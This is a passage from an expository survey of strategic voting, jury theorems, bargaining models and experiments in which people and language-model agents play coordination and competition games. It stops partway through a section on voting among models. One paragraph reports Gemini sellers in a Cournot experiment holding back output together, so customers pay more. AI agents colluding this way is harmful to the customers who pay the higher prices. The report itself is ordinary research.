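*How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) measures the damage strategic voting can do by comparing the final winner with the winner under honest voting. Under plurality, if agents start honestly and best-respond one at a time, the final winner has at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the honest winner. Veto and Borda do worse. Under veto, each agent votes against one option, and with four or more options the honest winner's score can exceed the final winner's by a factor that grows with the number of options. Under Borda, which awards points by rank, the factor can grow with the number of agents.

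The plurality guarantee is less impressive than it sounds. Kloeckner (2020) observes in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* that an option that starts two or more votes behind never receives a new vote in this model. Only options that were nearly tied for first place can therefore win, so the final winner has almost as many honest supporters as the original one.

Counting first choices also leaves out how the other agents rank the winner. In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, Kavner and Xia (2021) give agents some benefit from their lower choices, and prove that the group's loss can then grow in proportion to its size. In an example built like theirs, ten agents rank A-C-B, ten B-A-C, four C-A-B and five C-B-A. Honest ballots give A and B ten votes each and C nine, and A wins the tie. C's supporters then switch alternately to B and A, until B wins by 15 to 14. If each agent gets two points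 when its first choice wins and one when its second choice wins, A would have given the group 34 points and B gives it 25. With 299 agents in similar proportions, the loss grows from 9 points to 99.

However, revising ballots helps on average if every ranking is equally likely. When two options are nearly tied for the lead, supporters of the others end up choosing between them, so the one that the majority prefers wins. In the nine-agent table, A would give the group 7 points, while B and C, the two possible final winners, would give it 9 and 11.

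This result depends on how preferences are distributed. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, consider agents who rank A-B-C and B-C-A with probability p each, and otherwise put C first, with A and B equally likely to come second. For large, even numbers of agents, revising votes raises the group's average benefit if p is between 1/3 and 0.4, but lowers it between 0.4 and 0.5. A designer who doesn't know what agents want can't be sure that letting them revise will improve the outcome.

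### When there is a right answer

Jurors, unlike the agents so far, all want the same thing, which is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. They disagree only because they have different evidence. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a group like this. Suppose that each juror independently has a probability p > 1/2 of being right, and votes honestly. With an odd number n of jurors, the majority is right with probability

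Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. For n of three or more and p < 1, this is higher than p. It rises as jurors join in pairs, and it approaches 1. If p = 0.6, three jurors are right 65% of the time and 101 jurors about 98%.

The theorem assumes that jurors vote honestly. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that a strategic juror may have a reason to vote against her own evidence, even if all jurors share the same goal, as Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*. Her vote matters only when the others are tied, so she should consider what she could infer about the case from a tie.

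Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that three jurors decide by majority vote. Each juror receives a private clue, which points to guilt 90% of the time if the defendant is guilty and to innocence 60% of the time if the defendant is innocent. A juror whose clue points to guilt should, on that evidence alone, put the probability of guilt at 69%. But her vote changes the verdict only if the other two disagree. If they vote honestly, this means that two clues point to guilt and one to innocence. The probability of guilt is then only 46%, because clues for innocence are more reliable. She should therefore vote to acquit whatever her clue is.

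If only one juror always votes to acquit, the jury is right 82.5% of the time instead of 81%. As in any team, one member's best response can't hurt the others, but all three jurors can reason this way. If they all always vote to acquit, the jury is right only half the time, and no juror can change the verdict alone. A designer can prevent this by requiring all three votes for conviction. Honest voting is then a best response again, and the jury is right 83% of the time.

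Large groups can also make good decisions when their members vote strategically. Han and colleagues study voters in two camps that want opposite decisions once the facts are known. They show that if only sufficiently small coalitions can form, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the larger camp almost always gets the decision it would want if it knew the facts.

Even honest and fully rational experts can waste information when they vote, because a ballot doesn't show how confident they are. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, give an example in which experts advise on whether to buy or sell a stock. The right decision pays 1 and the wrong one −1. An expert sees either a bad sign, after which buying would pay −1 on average, or a milder one, after which it would pay −0.2. A fully rational expert says "sell" in both cases, so asking more such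 experts adds nothing, and the group earns 0.5 on average.

Suppose the experts choose by the logit formula with noise η = 0.4. They say "buy" 27% of the time after the milder sign, but less than 1% of the time after the bad one. One such expert earns only 0.43. But a vote to buy now means the expert probably saw the milder sign, which is more common when the stock is about to rise. If three noisy experts vote and the majority decides, the group earns 0.51, more than any number of fully rational experts. With five, it earns 0.53. The errors help because they depend on how strongly each expert favours selling, which the rational experts' votes don't show.

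Huang and colleagues also ask how to combine votes without knowing what the experts can observe. They judge each method by its worst-case regret, the most it could lose compared with a method designed with that knowledge. If the experts are noisy enough, majority voting has the lowest worst-case regret of all methods. The noise required depends on the size of the group. The model assumes that experts share the decision maker's goal and don't vote strategically.

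But a larger majority vote isn't always better. Each expert in the stock example says "buy" less than half the time even when the stock is about to rise, so the majority of a very large group would almost always say "sell", and its average payoff would fall back to 0.5.

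## How does it compare with bargaining?

A bargain, unlike a majority vote, needs every agent's consent. Agents who gain from an outcome can offer the others a side payment, which is something of value given in return for accepting it. How much an agent can insist on depends on the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they don't agree.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two bargainers should expect if they are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, without describing any offers, and proved that only one outcome meets them all. Osborne (2018) teaches a modern version with four conditions. No other available outcome is better for both bargainers. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally. The units used to measure each bargainer's payoffs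 don't affect the outcome. Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for the payoffs at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the available outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

We can see why by rescaling the payoffs so that this outcome gives each bargainer a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could agree on a lottery that gave it a small chance, and the product of their gains would rise above 1. The available outcomes therefore all lie within a larger, symmetric set of outcomes whose gains add up to at most 2. The first two conditions select equal gains of 1 from this larger set. By the last condition, removing the unavailable outcomes doesn't change that selection.

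In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money. The product of their gains is highest if Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over is a wasteful way to compensate Jack. If they had money and these numbers were dollar values, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each would gain $9.

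Two rational bargainers who follow this rule do not behave like one rational person. Suppose one outcome gives them gains of 2 and 0, and another gives 0 and 2. The product of the gains is 0 in each case, but a coin toss between the outcomes gives each bargainer an expected gain of 1, for a product of 1, so they choose it. A person who obeys the standard axioms of choice under risk would never value a gamble above all its prizes. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that no group preference satisfying those axioms would produce Nash's solution.

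### What happens if they disagree

In the two-agent auction example, with costs of 10 and 7 for option 1 and 4 and 9 for option 2, a unit of the traded asset is worth 0.8 to the first agent and 1.2 to the second. Suppose that a fair coin decides if they can't agree, so that their expected costs are 7 and 8. Without side payments they have nothing to negotiate about, since any change in the odds helps one agent and hurts the other. But if they choose option 2 and the first agent pays t units, the product of their gains is

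(3 − 0.8t)(1.2t − 1),

which is highest when t is about 2.29. This is halfway between the most the first agent would pay (3.75 units) and the least the second would accept (0.83).

Other disagreement points lead to the same option but very different payments:

| If they disagree | First agent pays | First agent's final cost | Second agent's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
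| Coin toss | 2.29 | 5.83 | 6.25 |
| Option 1 | 4.58 | 7.67 | 3.50 |

The auction of Im and colleagues also selected option 2, with final costs of 4.8 and 7.8. The first agent pays 1 unit, because it has promised 2 units for option 2 and the second agent promises 1 back by naming the same option. Both agents do better than with the coin toss, but the first gains 2.2 and the second only 0.2. Nash's solution would give the same payment if disagreement led to option 1 about 22% of the time. If disagreement always led to option 1, the second agent would do better by refusing to take part, because its cost would be 7 instead of 7.8. The auction's rules don't depend on what would happen without an agreement, so they can't prevent this.

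### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions don't specify how bargainers would reach the solution. Ariel Rubinstein proposed a procedure in 1982, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Two players have a dollar to divide. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer after a delay. They can continue indefinitely, but each round of delay multiplies the value of player i's eventual share by δ_i, which is less than 1. Each player's plan must be a best response from every point in the talks onward, so neither can rely on a threat they wouldn't carry out.

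Let x be the share that the first player keeps when making an offer, and y the share that the second keeps. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. The first player therefore keeps

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both players have δ = 0.9, the first asks for 53 cents and the second accepts the other 47 at once. If the second player's δ is 0.8, the first gets 71 cents. When the players are equally patient, the split approaches 50-50 as the delay between offers shrinks towards zero.

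Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that the outcome approaches Nash's solution more generally, provided one picks the right disagreement point. That point is what players get after talks collapse if the risk of collapse is their reason to settle, or what they get by bargaining forever without agreeing if they are only impatient.

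An alternative that a player can take up at will affects the bargain differently from a disagreement payoff. Suppose the second player could walk away and collect 40 cents elsewhere. If this were her disagreement payoff, Nash's formula would give her 70 cents. With alternating offers between very patient players, she still gets about 50, because nobody believes that she would leave for 40. The alternative matters only if it is worth more than 50 cents, and then she gets what it is worth. For two aircraft, a coin toss is a disagreement point if a controller might end the talks at any moment by tossing a coin, but not if it is only an option that either pilot may request.

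These players need far more foresight than an agent that looks only at its stepwise payoff. A second player who looked only that far would accept a single cent, because she would get nothing if she refused and the talks stopped. The second player gets half instead because both players can work out what would follow a refusal. They also have to know fine details of the situation. If each round costs the players a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the prize, and the first player's cost is even slightly lower, the first player gets the whole dollar. If they can divide the dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

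A designer can't get Nash's solution simply by installing such a procedure. Duman and Trockel (2016) modify the game so that its equilibrium matches the solution exactly, but they find that this is a genuine implementation only if the players' possible preferences are extremely restricted.

### Conceding step by step

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had described bargainers with a shorter horizon in 1930. Each has made a proposal, and each can either accept the other's or hold out for its own and risk a breakdown. If G is an agent's gain over the disagreement point from its own proposal, and H its gain from the other's, the highest risk of breakdown it would accept in order to hold out is

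r = (G − H)/G.

Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent with the lower r concedes next, because it has more to lose from a breakdown relative to what it could win.

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin used this rule in their monotonic concession protocol for software agents, set out in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). Both agents make proposals at the same time. They have a deal if either agent is offered at least as much as it asked for. If not, each agent either concedes something or repeats its proposal, and neither may take back a concession. The talks fail if both repeat their proposals.

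Suppose the two agents in the auction example use this protocol, with a coin toss as the disagreement point and payments in whole units. The first agent proposes option 2 with a payment of 1, and the second proposes option 2 with a payment of 3. The first agent would gain 2.2 from its own proposal and 0.6 from the other's, so its r is 73%. The second would gain 2.6 from its own proposal and 0.2 from the other's, so its r is 92%. The first agent has the lower r, so it raises its offer to 2, which would give each agent a gain of 1.4. Now the first agent's r is 57% and the second's is 46%, so the second agent lowers its demand to 2 and they agree. In the auction, by contrast, the second agent gave way first.

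The rule leads to Nash's solution because the agent with the lower r always has the proposal with the lower product of gains. Here the product is 0.44 for a payment of 1, 1.96 for a payment of 2, and 1.56 for a payment of 3. When an agent concedes just enough that its opponent must concede next, its new proposal has a higher product than the opponent's. Like the potential in a potential game, the product can't rise forever. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) set out the connection between Zeuthen's theory and Nash's. Rasmusen builds a different model on the similar intuition that whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

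Zeuthen's agents look only one concession ahead, but each must know the other's payoffs and disagreement point to calculate the other's r and work out whose turn it is to concede.

### Bargaining with several neighbours

An agent with several possible partners can use one as leverage against another. Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2018), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, study agents who can each make a deal with at most one neighbour. In each round, agents tell every neighbour how much they could currently earn elsewhere. If i and j can share w dollars, and their best alternatives are worth α_i and α_j, then i offers j

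α_j + (w − α_i − α_j)/2,

as long as the alternatives don't add up to more than w. This is Nash's solution for the pair, with their current alternatives as the disagreement point.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D stand in a line. A and B can share $8, B and C can share $6, and C and D can share $2. At first nobody has an alternative, so A offers B $4 and C offers B $3. In the next round, B could get $3 from C, so A has to offer B $3 plus half of the remaining $5, or $5.50. After six rounds the offers stop changing. A deals with B and keeps $1.50, while B gets $6.50. C and D get $1 each. B earns $2.50 more than an even split because C would pay B up to $5, even though B and C never trade.

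Bayati and colleagues call such an outcome balanced, because both partners in every deal gain equally over their best alternatives, and no two agents could do better by leaving their deals for each other. They prove that the offers always converge if agents move their estimates only part of the way towards each new value. If no deal is worth more than $1 and agents move halfway each time, then after 128 rounds every estimate is within 10 cents of what the current offers imply, however large the network is. The right pairs can take much longer to emerge, and exponentially long if some agents have more bargaining power than others. Some networks have no balanced outcome. For example, if any two of three agents can share $1, the one left out can always offer a member of the pair a better deal.

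The agents use only local information, but it isn't clear where they would get it. Bayati and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how an agent learns a neighbour's best alternative, how agents would know that the offers had converged, or why they would wait for this instead of closing a deal early. B also has a reason to lie, because A would offer $7.50 if B claimed it could get $7 elsewhere.

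### When the other side's value is private

Bargainers who know nothing about each other can still try out prices. In an example by Osborne and Rubinstein, a seller has a good worth 0 to her and 4 to the buyer. She names a price of 1, 2 or 3, and he names the most he will pay, also 1, 2 or 3. If his limit is at least her price, they trade at her price. Any of the three prices is a Nash equilibrium if both name it, and Nash's bargaining solution would be 2. But if buyers and sellers try each number once and keep the one that did best, the only sampling equilibrium is 3.

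A buyer who sets a limit of 1 gets nothing unless the seller in that trial asks for 1. Even then, he may do just as well with a higher limit, because he pays only what the seller asks. Buyers therefore choose a limit of 1 less often than sellers ask for 1. But a seller finds 1 best only if her trial of 2 met a buyer with a limit of 1, so sellers can't ask for 1 more often than buyers set it as their limit. Both can be true only if nobody chooses 1. The same argument then eliminates 2. A low limit would help buyers if sellers noticed and adapted to it, but to a buyer comparing his own trials, it just seems to lose him purchases.

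This seller and buyer at least always trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that strategic traders can't always do so when they should. Each trader knows only their own value for the good and the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Then no method of trading has all of these properties:

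- In equilibrium, the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- No trader, whatever their value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.

The result covers every set of rules, because a mediator could ask both traders for their values in confidence and then carry out whatever they would have done under those rules. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, that trader could also have gained by acting differently under the original rules. So it is enough to rule out methods in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

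Getting honest reports costs money because a buyer wants to understate the value of the good and a seller wants to overstate it. A mediator could remove both temptations by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's, so that neither report affects the reporter's own price. But the mediator would lose the difference on each sale. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected loss per buyer-seller pair is 1/6, as much as the entire expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would secure both honest reports and every mutually beneficial trade.

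Without a subsidy, the best these traders can do is trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. They can do this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the good is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, she asks for 0.52, he offers 0.48, and they don't trade. On average, the traders achieve 84% of the possible gains from trade.

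In this setting, a fixed price of 0.5, which both traders can only accept or refuse, achieves 75% of the possible gains, a little less than the most sophisticated bargaining. Each trader does best by comparing the price with their own value, so neither needs to predict the other's behaviour. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that some fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is lower than the buyer's median value.

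The theorem has exceptions. If every possible buyer values the good more than every possible seller, any price in between works. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another example, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 always leads to the right decision. They also assume that how much a trader values money doesn't depend on who ends up with the good. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade can be possible without this assumption. But the result remains a standard reference point for negotiations over mergers, patents and labour contracts, as Figueroa (2026) describes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

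It also applies to a choice between two plans. Suppose the second agent in the auction example is entitled to option 1 unless it agrees to give up that option. The first agent is then like a buyer who would pay up to 7.5 units for option 2, and the second is like a seller who needs at least 1.67. If these figures are private and their possible ranges overlap, no voluntary, self-financing procedure can always select the option worth more in units of the asset. A different disagreement point, such as a coin toss, can change this. A coin toss is like giving each agent half the right to choose, and Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with equal shares can divide their property efficiently even if their values are private.

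The trading auction does not get around the theorem, because Im and colleagues assume that agents take part and follow the rule even when holding out would benefit them. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025), which uses the auction for air traffic, reports that it often leads to lower total costs and fairer outcomes than voting, though neither is formally guaranteed.

### Does bargaining need more disclosure than an auction?

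Im and colleagues argue that their auction protects privacy, whereas bargaining requires agents to disclose their utilities or preferences. They cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but it doesn't support the claim about bargaining. Its confidential reports to a mediator are a device for proving results about all procedures, including auctions. In the game where traders split the difference, they announce prices rather than their values.

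The claim is true of some bargaining methods. Agents can't apply Nash's formula or Zeuthen's rule without knowing each other's payoffs, and Bayati and colleagues' agents have to reveal their best alternatives. Rubinstein's players also know each other's preferences, but not because they disclose them during the talks. In a real market, people can exchange offers without this knowledge, but they may then fail to agree.

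The auction also reveals information about agents' costs. Agents broadcast only their choices, but everyone can work out the resulting offers and payments. When the second agent in the example first names option 1, it turns down a net advantage of 1 unit for option 2, so observers learn that option 2 costs it at least 1 unit more than option 1. When it switches to option 2, the advantage is 3 units, so the extra cost is at most 3. The true figure is 1.67. Smaller trading units would narrow the range.

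Traders who split the difference can reveal even more about their values. Anyone who knows the equilibrium and hears a seller ask for 0.52 can calculate that the good is worth about 0.4 to her. With a fixed price of 0.5, they would learn only that it is worth less than 0.5 to her. How much agents disclose depends on how finely their moves vary with their values and on who sees those moves. Auctions can differ widely in both respects, and so can bargaining procedures.

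## What do experiments with people and language-model agents show?

Whether agents follow a local best response and whether their group does well are separate questions, and many experiments address only one of them.

### People playing for 200 rounds

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, tested whether sampling equilibria predict people's choices better than Nash equilibrium does. They divided 864 students at the University of Bonn into 108 groups of eight, and each group played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Four students in each group always played as player 1 and four as player 2, and a computer paired them at random in every round. Players knew all the payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after each round. They played for money and earned about €24 on average.

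Every game has two actions per player and a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise. In one game, player 1 has these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays down | 9 | 10 |

The two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so player 2 wants player 1 to do badly. If player 2 plays left with probability q, player 1 averages 10q from up and 10 − q from down. These are equal at q = 10/11, so player 2 plays left 91% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. By a similar calculation, player 1 plays up 9% of the time. The students played up 8% of the time, but they played left only 69% of the time.

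Sampling comes much closer. Suppose each player recalls seven choices by opponents and best-responds to them. Player 1 then plays up only if all seven were left, because six out of seven is less than 10/11. Player 2 plays left only if all seven were down. If p is the share of up, then

p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷,

which gives 6% up and 66% left. Payoff samplers who try each action six times would play up 7% of the time and left about 65%. The theories differ less in games whose equilibrium is closer to even odds. In one of these, Nash equilibrium predicts 45% up and 64% left, and the students played 45% and 60%.

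Selten and Chmura originally ranked five theories, with both sampling equilibria ahead of quantal response equilibrium (in which players choose with noise) and Nash equilibrium last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, corrected errors in the calculations and found that Nash equilibrium still fit clearly worst, but the other four theories fit about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but argued from a different statistical test that the sampling equilibria still beat quantal response equilibrium over all the games together.

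A good fit doesn't prove that people sample. The students could see their opponents' choices, which a payoff sampler ignores. Selten and Chmura also picked six trials per action because that number fitted their data best. Selten and colleagues point out that the best-fitting number of recalled choices ranges from 1 to 12 across the data sets in the comment.

In half of the games, the players' joint payoff is fixed, so no mistake can change the pair's total. The other six games add a bonus, which player 1 gets whenever player 2 plays right and player 2 gets whenever player 1 plays up. The bonuses don't change either player's best responses or the Nash equilibrium, but every choice of right or up now raises the pair's total. In the bonus version of the game above, a pair would collect 0.18 bonuses per round at the Nash equilibrium, while the students collected 0.58. They collected more than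 the equilibrium number in all six games, so departing from equilibrium made them better off as a group.

Much of this was luck, since students who played the first version, without bonuses, already chose up or right a combined 0.39 times per round. The rest could be deliberate kindness, because participants in a pilot experiment often reported trying to cooperate. But in two of the six games, the students made these choices slightly less often when there was a bonus.

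### People in networks

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of "Noise" in Coordination Games*, checked whether each decision in a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks was a best response, which frequencies alone can't show. Of all decisions, 96% were best responses to the current situation. People deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, as log-linear learning assumes. Deviations also varied with the payoffs people had received, in ways that suggest trial and error, and some people deviated more than others.

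This is strong evidence that people follow the rule when they can see what their neighbours are doing and want to match them. The remaining 4% still matters for the group. If 20 people deviate independently at that rate, at least one deviates in more than half of all rounds, and a few errors in the right place can start a change of convention.

Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, measured group success. Each participant controlled the colour of one point in a network, and all shared the goal of reaching a state in which no two neighbours matched. Groups had the most trouble in networks where a few people had very many neighbours. They did better in networks based on rings, and best when the ring also had some long-distance links. Showing people more than their neighbours' colours helped in the ring-based networks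 but hurt in the networks with a few highly connected people.

### Language models that look one round ahead

Large language models are programs that are trained on text and can follow written instructions. Developers increasingly use them as agents that make decisions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Google's Gemini Pro play Cournot's sellers. In one version, the price is 15 minus total sales. Two sellers who best-respond to each other each end up selling 5 and earning 25, but each would earn about 28 if both sold 3.75.

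The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When told to maximise their payoff for the current round only, they best-responded and converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their actions very slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first moves. They cooperated when also told that they could all gain by holding back. In one run, both sellers started at 5, one dropped to 4, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth round. Cooperation weakened as the end approached. One seller went up to 4.5 in the ninth round, and there was an exact best response in the last round.

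These agents can follow a local best response, but they earn more when they don't, and their customers then pay 7.5 instead of 5. The experiment is weaker evidence that language models cooperate on their own. For another game, the prompt even advised agents to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an uncooperative one. Stronger models might find such a strategy without the advice, which would make the one-round instruction more important to anyone who wants sellers to compete.

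In larger groups, the agents cooperated if they could observe each other's actions, but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. An agent that best-responds needs only the total, because that is all its payoff depends on.

### Neighbours who move at the same time

Two neighbours with the same colour will keep clashing if they always switch together. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can avoid this. It placed 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring with two colours, where at least one clash is unavoidable. The agents couldn't communicate and all moved at once. Each saw its own history and its neighbours' colours, and could write itself a private note for the next round.

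Parsaee and colleagues scored each run from 0, if the number of clashes stayed as it was at the start, to 100, if only the unavoidable clash remained throughout:

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| o3 | 73 | 58 | 70 |
| Fixed rule with random timing | 75 | 80 | 83 |

GPT-4.1 Nano is a small OpenAI model, and o3 is an older OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The o3 agents usually began with the local best response, picking a colour that their neighbours weren't using. After seeing the whole ring flip back and forth, some wrote themselves notes to wait a turn before switching. The agents that stopped following the best-response rule did better than those that kept following it.

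The fixed rule needs no reasoning, since each agent simply reconsiders its colour with a probability of 30% per round. If three agents in a ring all have the same colour, they stay stuck only when all of them switch or none does, so they escape in 63% of rounds (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³). The rule's weakness is that agents keep changing colour later on. The number of clashes rose in 7% to 11% of steps, compared with no more than about 1% with o3.

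Stronger models probably won't fail as the weaker ones did. In a few trials with three agents, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the minimum of one clash. One GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the smallest identification number should switch while the others stay, which is a standard solution in computer science. Stronger models will still need something that tells agents apart, because identical agents with identical information and no randomness will keep making identical moves.

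### Neighbours who exchange messages

In *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), agents could send messages to their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds before each announced its decision. In one of the five tasks, agents in a network of 4, 8 or 16 had to choose colours different from their neighbours'. The number of colours was always one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so every agent could find a colour that none of its neighbours used. Agents that took turns to best-respond would therefore always have succeeded.

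Gemini 2.5 Pro coloured 62% of the networks correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58% and GPT-4.1 mini only 5%. Most models did much better at agreeing on a common value, and several succeeded almost every time. In the transcripts, some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others adopted one without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network.

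The results measure whether the group succeeded, not whether individual agents best-responded. One wrong agent also makes the whole network count as a failure. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 44% for 16 agents and less than 1% for 100. When Grötschla and colleagues tried networks of 100 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to nearly zero. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but large groups will remain a harder test for any model that makes occasional errors.

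*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same message system and distinguishes two kinds of task. Agents can solve some tasks with information from their neighbours alone, such as colouring with plenty of colours, or pairing up until no two neighbours are both unpaired. Other tasks require coordination across the network, such as colouring with only three colours or forming as many pairs as possible. Groups of 16 agents received either no guidance or parts of a known algorithm in which agents make proposals to their neighbours and settle conflicts by fixed priorities.

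The table gives the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale where a single mistake counts as 0.69 and three mistakes as 2.30:

| Guidance | Many colours | Three colours | Pairing until stuck | Most pairs possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Parts of the algorithm, in words | 0.55 | 1.92 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Parts of the algorithm, as pseudocode | 0.34 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
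| Complete algorithm, as pseudocode | 0.76 | 1.89 | 2.61 | 1.85 |

Partial guidance helped the agents, most of all in the easiest colouring task. Agents given complete guidance did worse at pairing than agents given none, although an ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every instance of the two locally solvable tasks. The agents evidently failed to carry out the procedure, so their errors aren't evidence against it. The program also made mistakes with three colours, because the algorithm uses only local information.

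A stronger model should be better at following pseudocode, so complete instructions may no longer hurt its performance. If it followed the algorithm exactly, it would still make the algorithm's mistakes. The other two models were much smaller. Guidance generally helped Llama 3.1 8B but made little difference to Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Agreeing without negotiation

Agents with a shared objective may not need messages if they can predict each other's choices. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team's objective was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. The robots ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. If two robots preferred the same goal, each used its own copy of a language model to decide which robot should have it.

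In one example, the first robot is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from its alternative. The second robot is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from its alternative. The team's payoff is minus the number of steps until both arrive, with a penalty for disagreement:

| | Second robot names the first | Second robot names the second |
|---|---|---|
| First robot names the first | −8 | −10 |
| First robot names the second | −11 | −5 |

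Both agreements are Nash equilibria, so the robots can't choose between them by best response alone. The fixed rule used for comparison always gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot, which makes the team take three extra steps here.

Sinishaw and colleagues ran seven small models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. Five of the seven agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of them:

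| Model | First-round agreement | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

On average, every model beat the fixed rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The true gains are probably larger, because the averages leave out runs that took more than 100 steps, and the fixed rule had more of those runs with every model. The best possible assignment takes 13.17 steps, so the optimality gap is about 4% for Gemma 4 E4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B.

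Here too, frequent agreement did not guarantee a good outcome. Qwen2.5-VL agreed almost as often as the Gemma models but finished later, because its initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts. A simple program that sends robots to the nearest goal took 16.11 steps, and both Llama models did worse.

The high agreement rates are less surprising given that the robots used identical copies of one model, set to give its most likely answer, and received nearly identical prompts. Robots running different models might agree less often. The prompts also contained the payoff of every possible agreement, so a short program that always picked the highest one, with a fixed rule for ties, would have agreed every time. Stronger models may well do the same in cases like this, but the study doesn't show how they would do when agents have different information.

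### Voting and consensus among models

Like the jurors in Condorcet's theorem, language-model agents can also pool their answers to a question that has a right answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares three ways to do this. Under consensus, agents take turns accepting or rejecting the previous answer until enough of them agree. Under voting, they discuss the question for three rounds, write their own answers and vote. Under the third method, a separate agent acts as a judge and writes the final answer.

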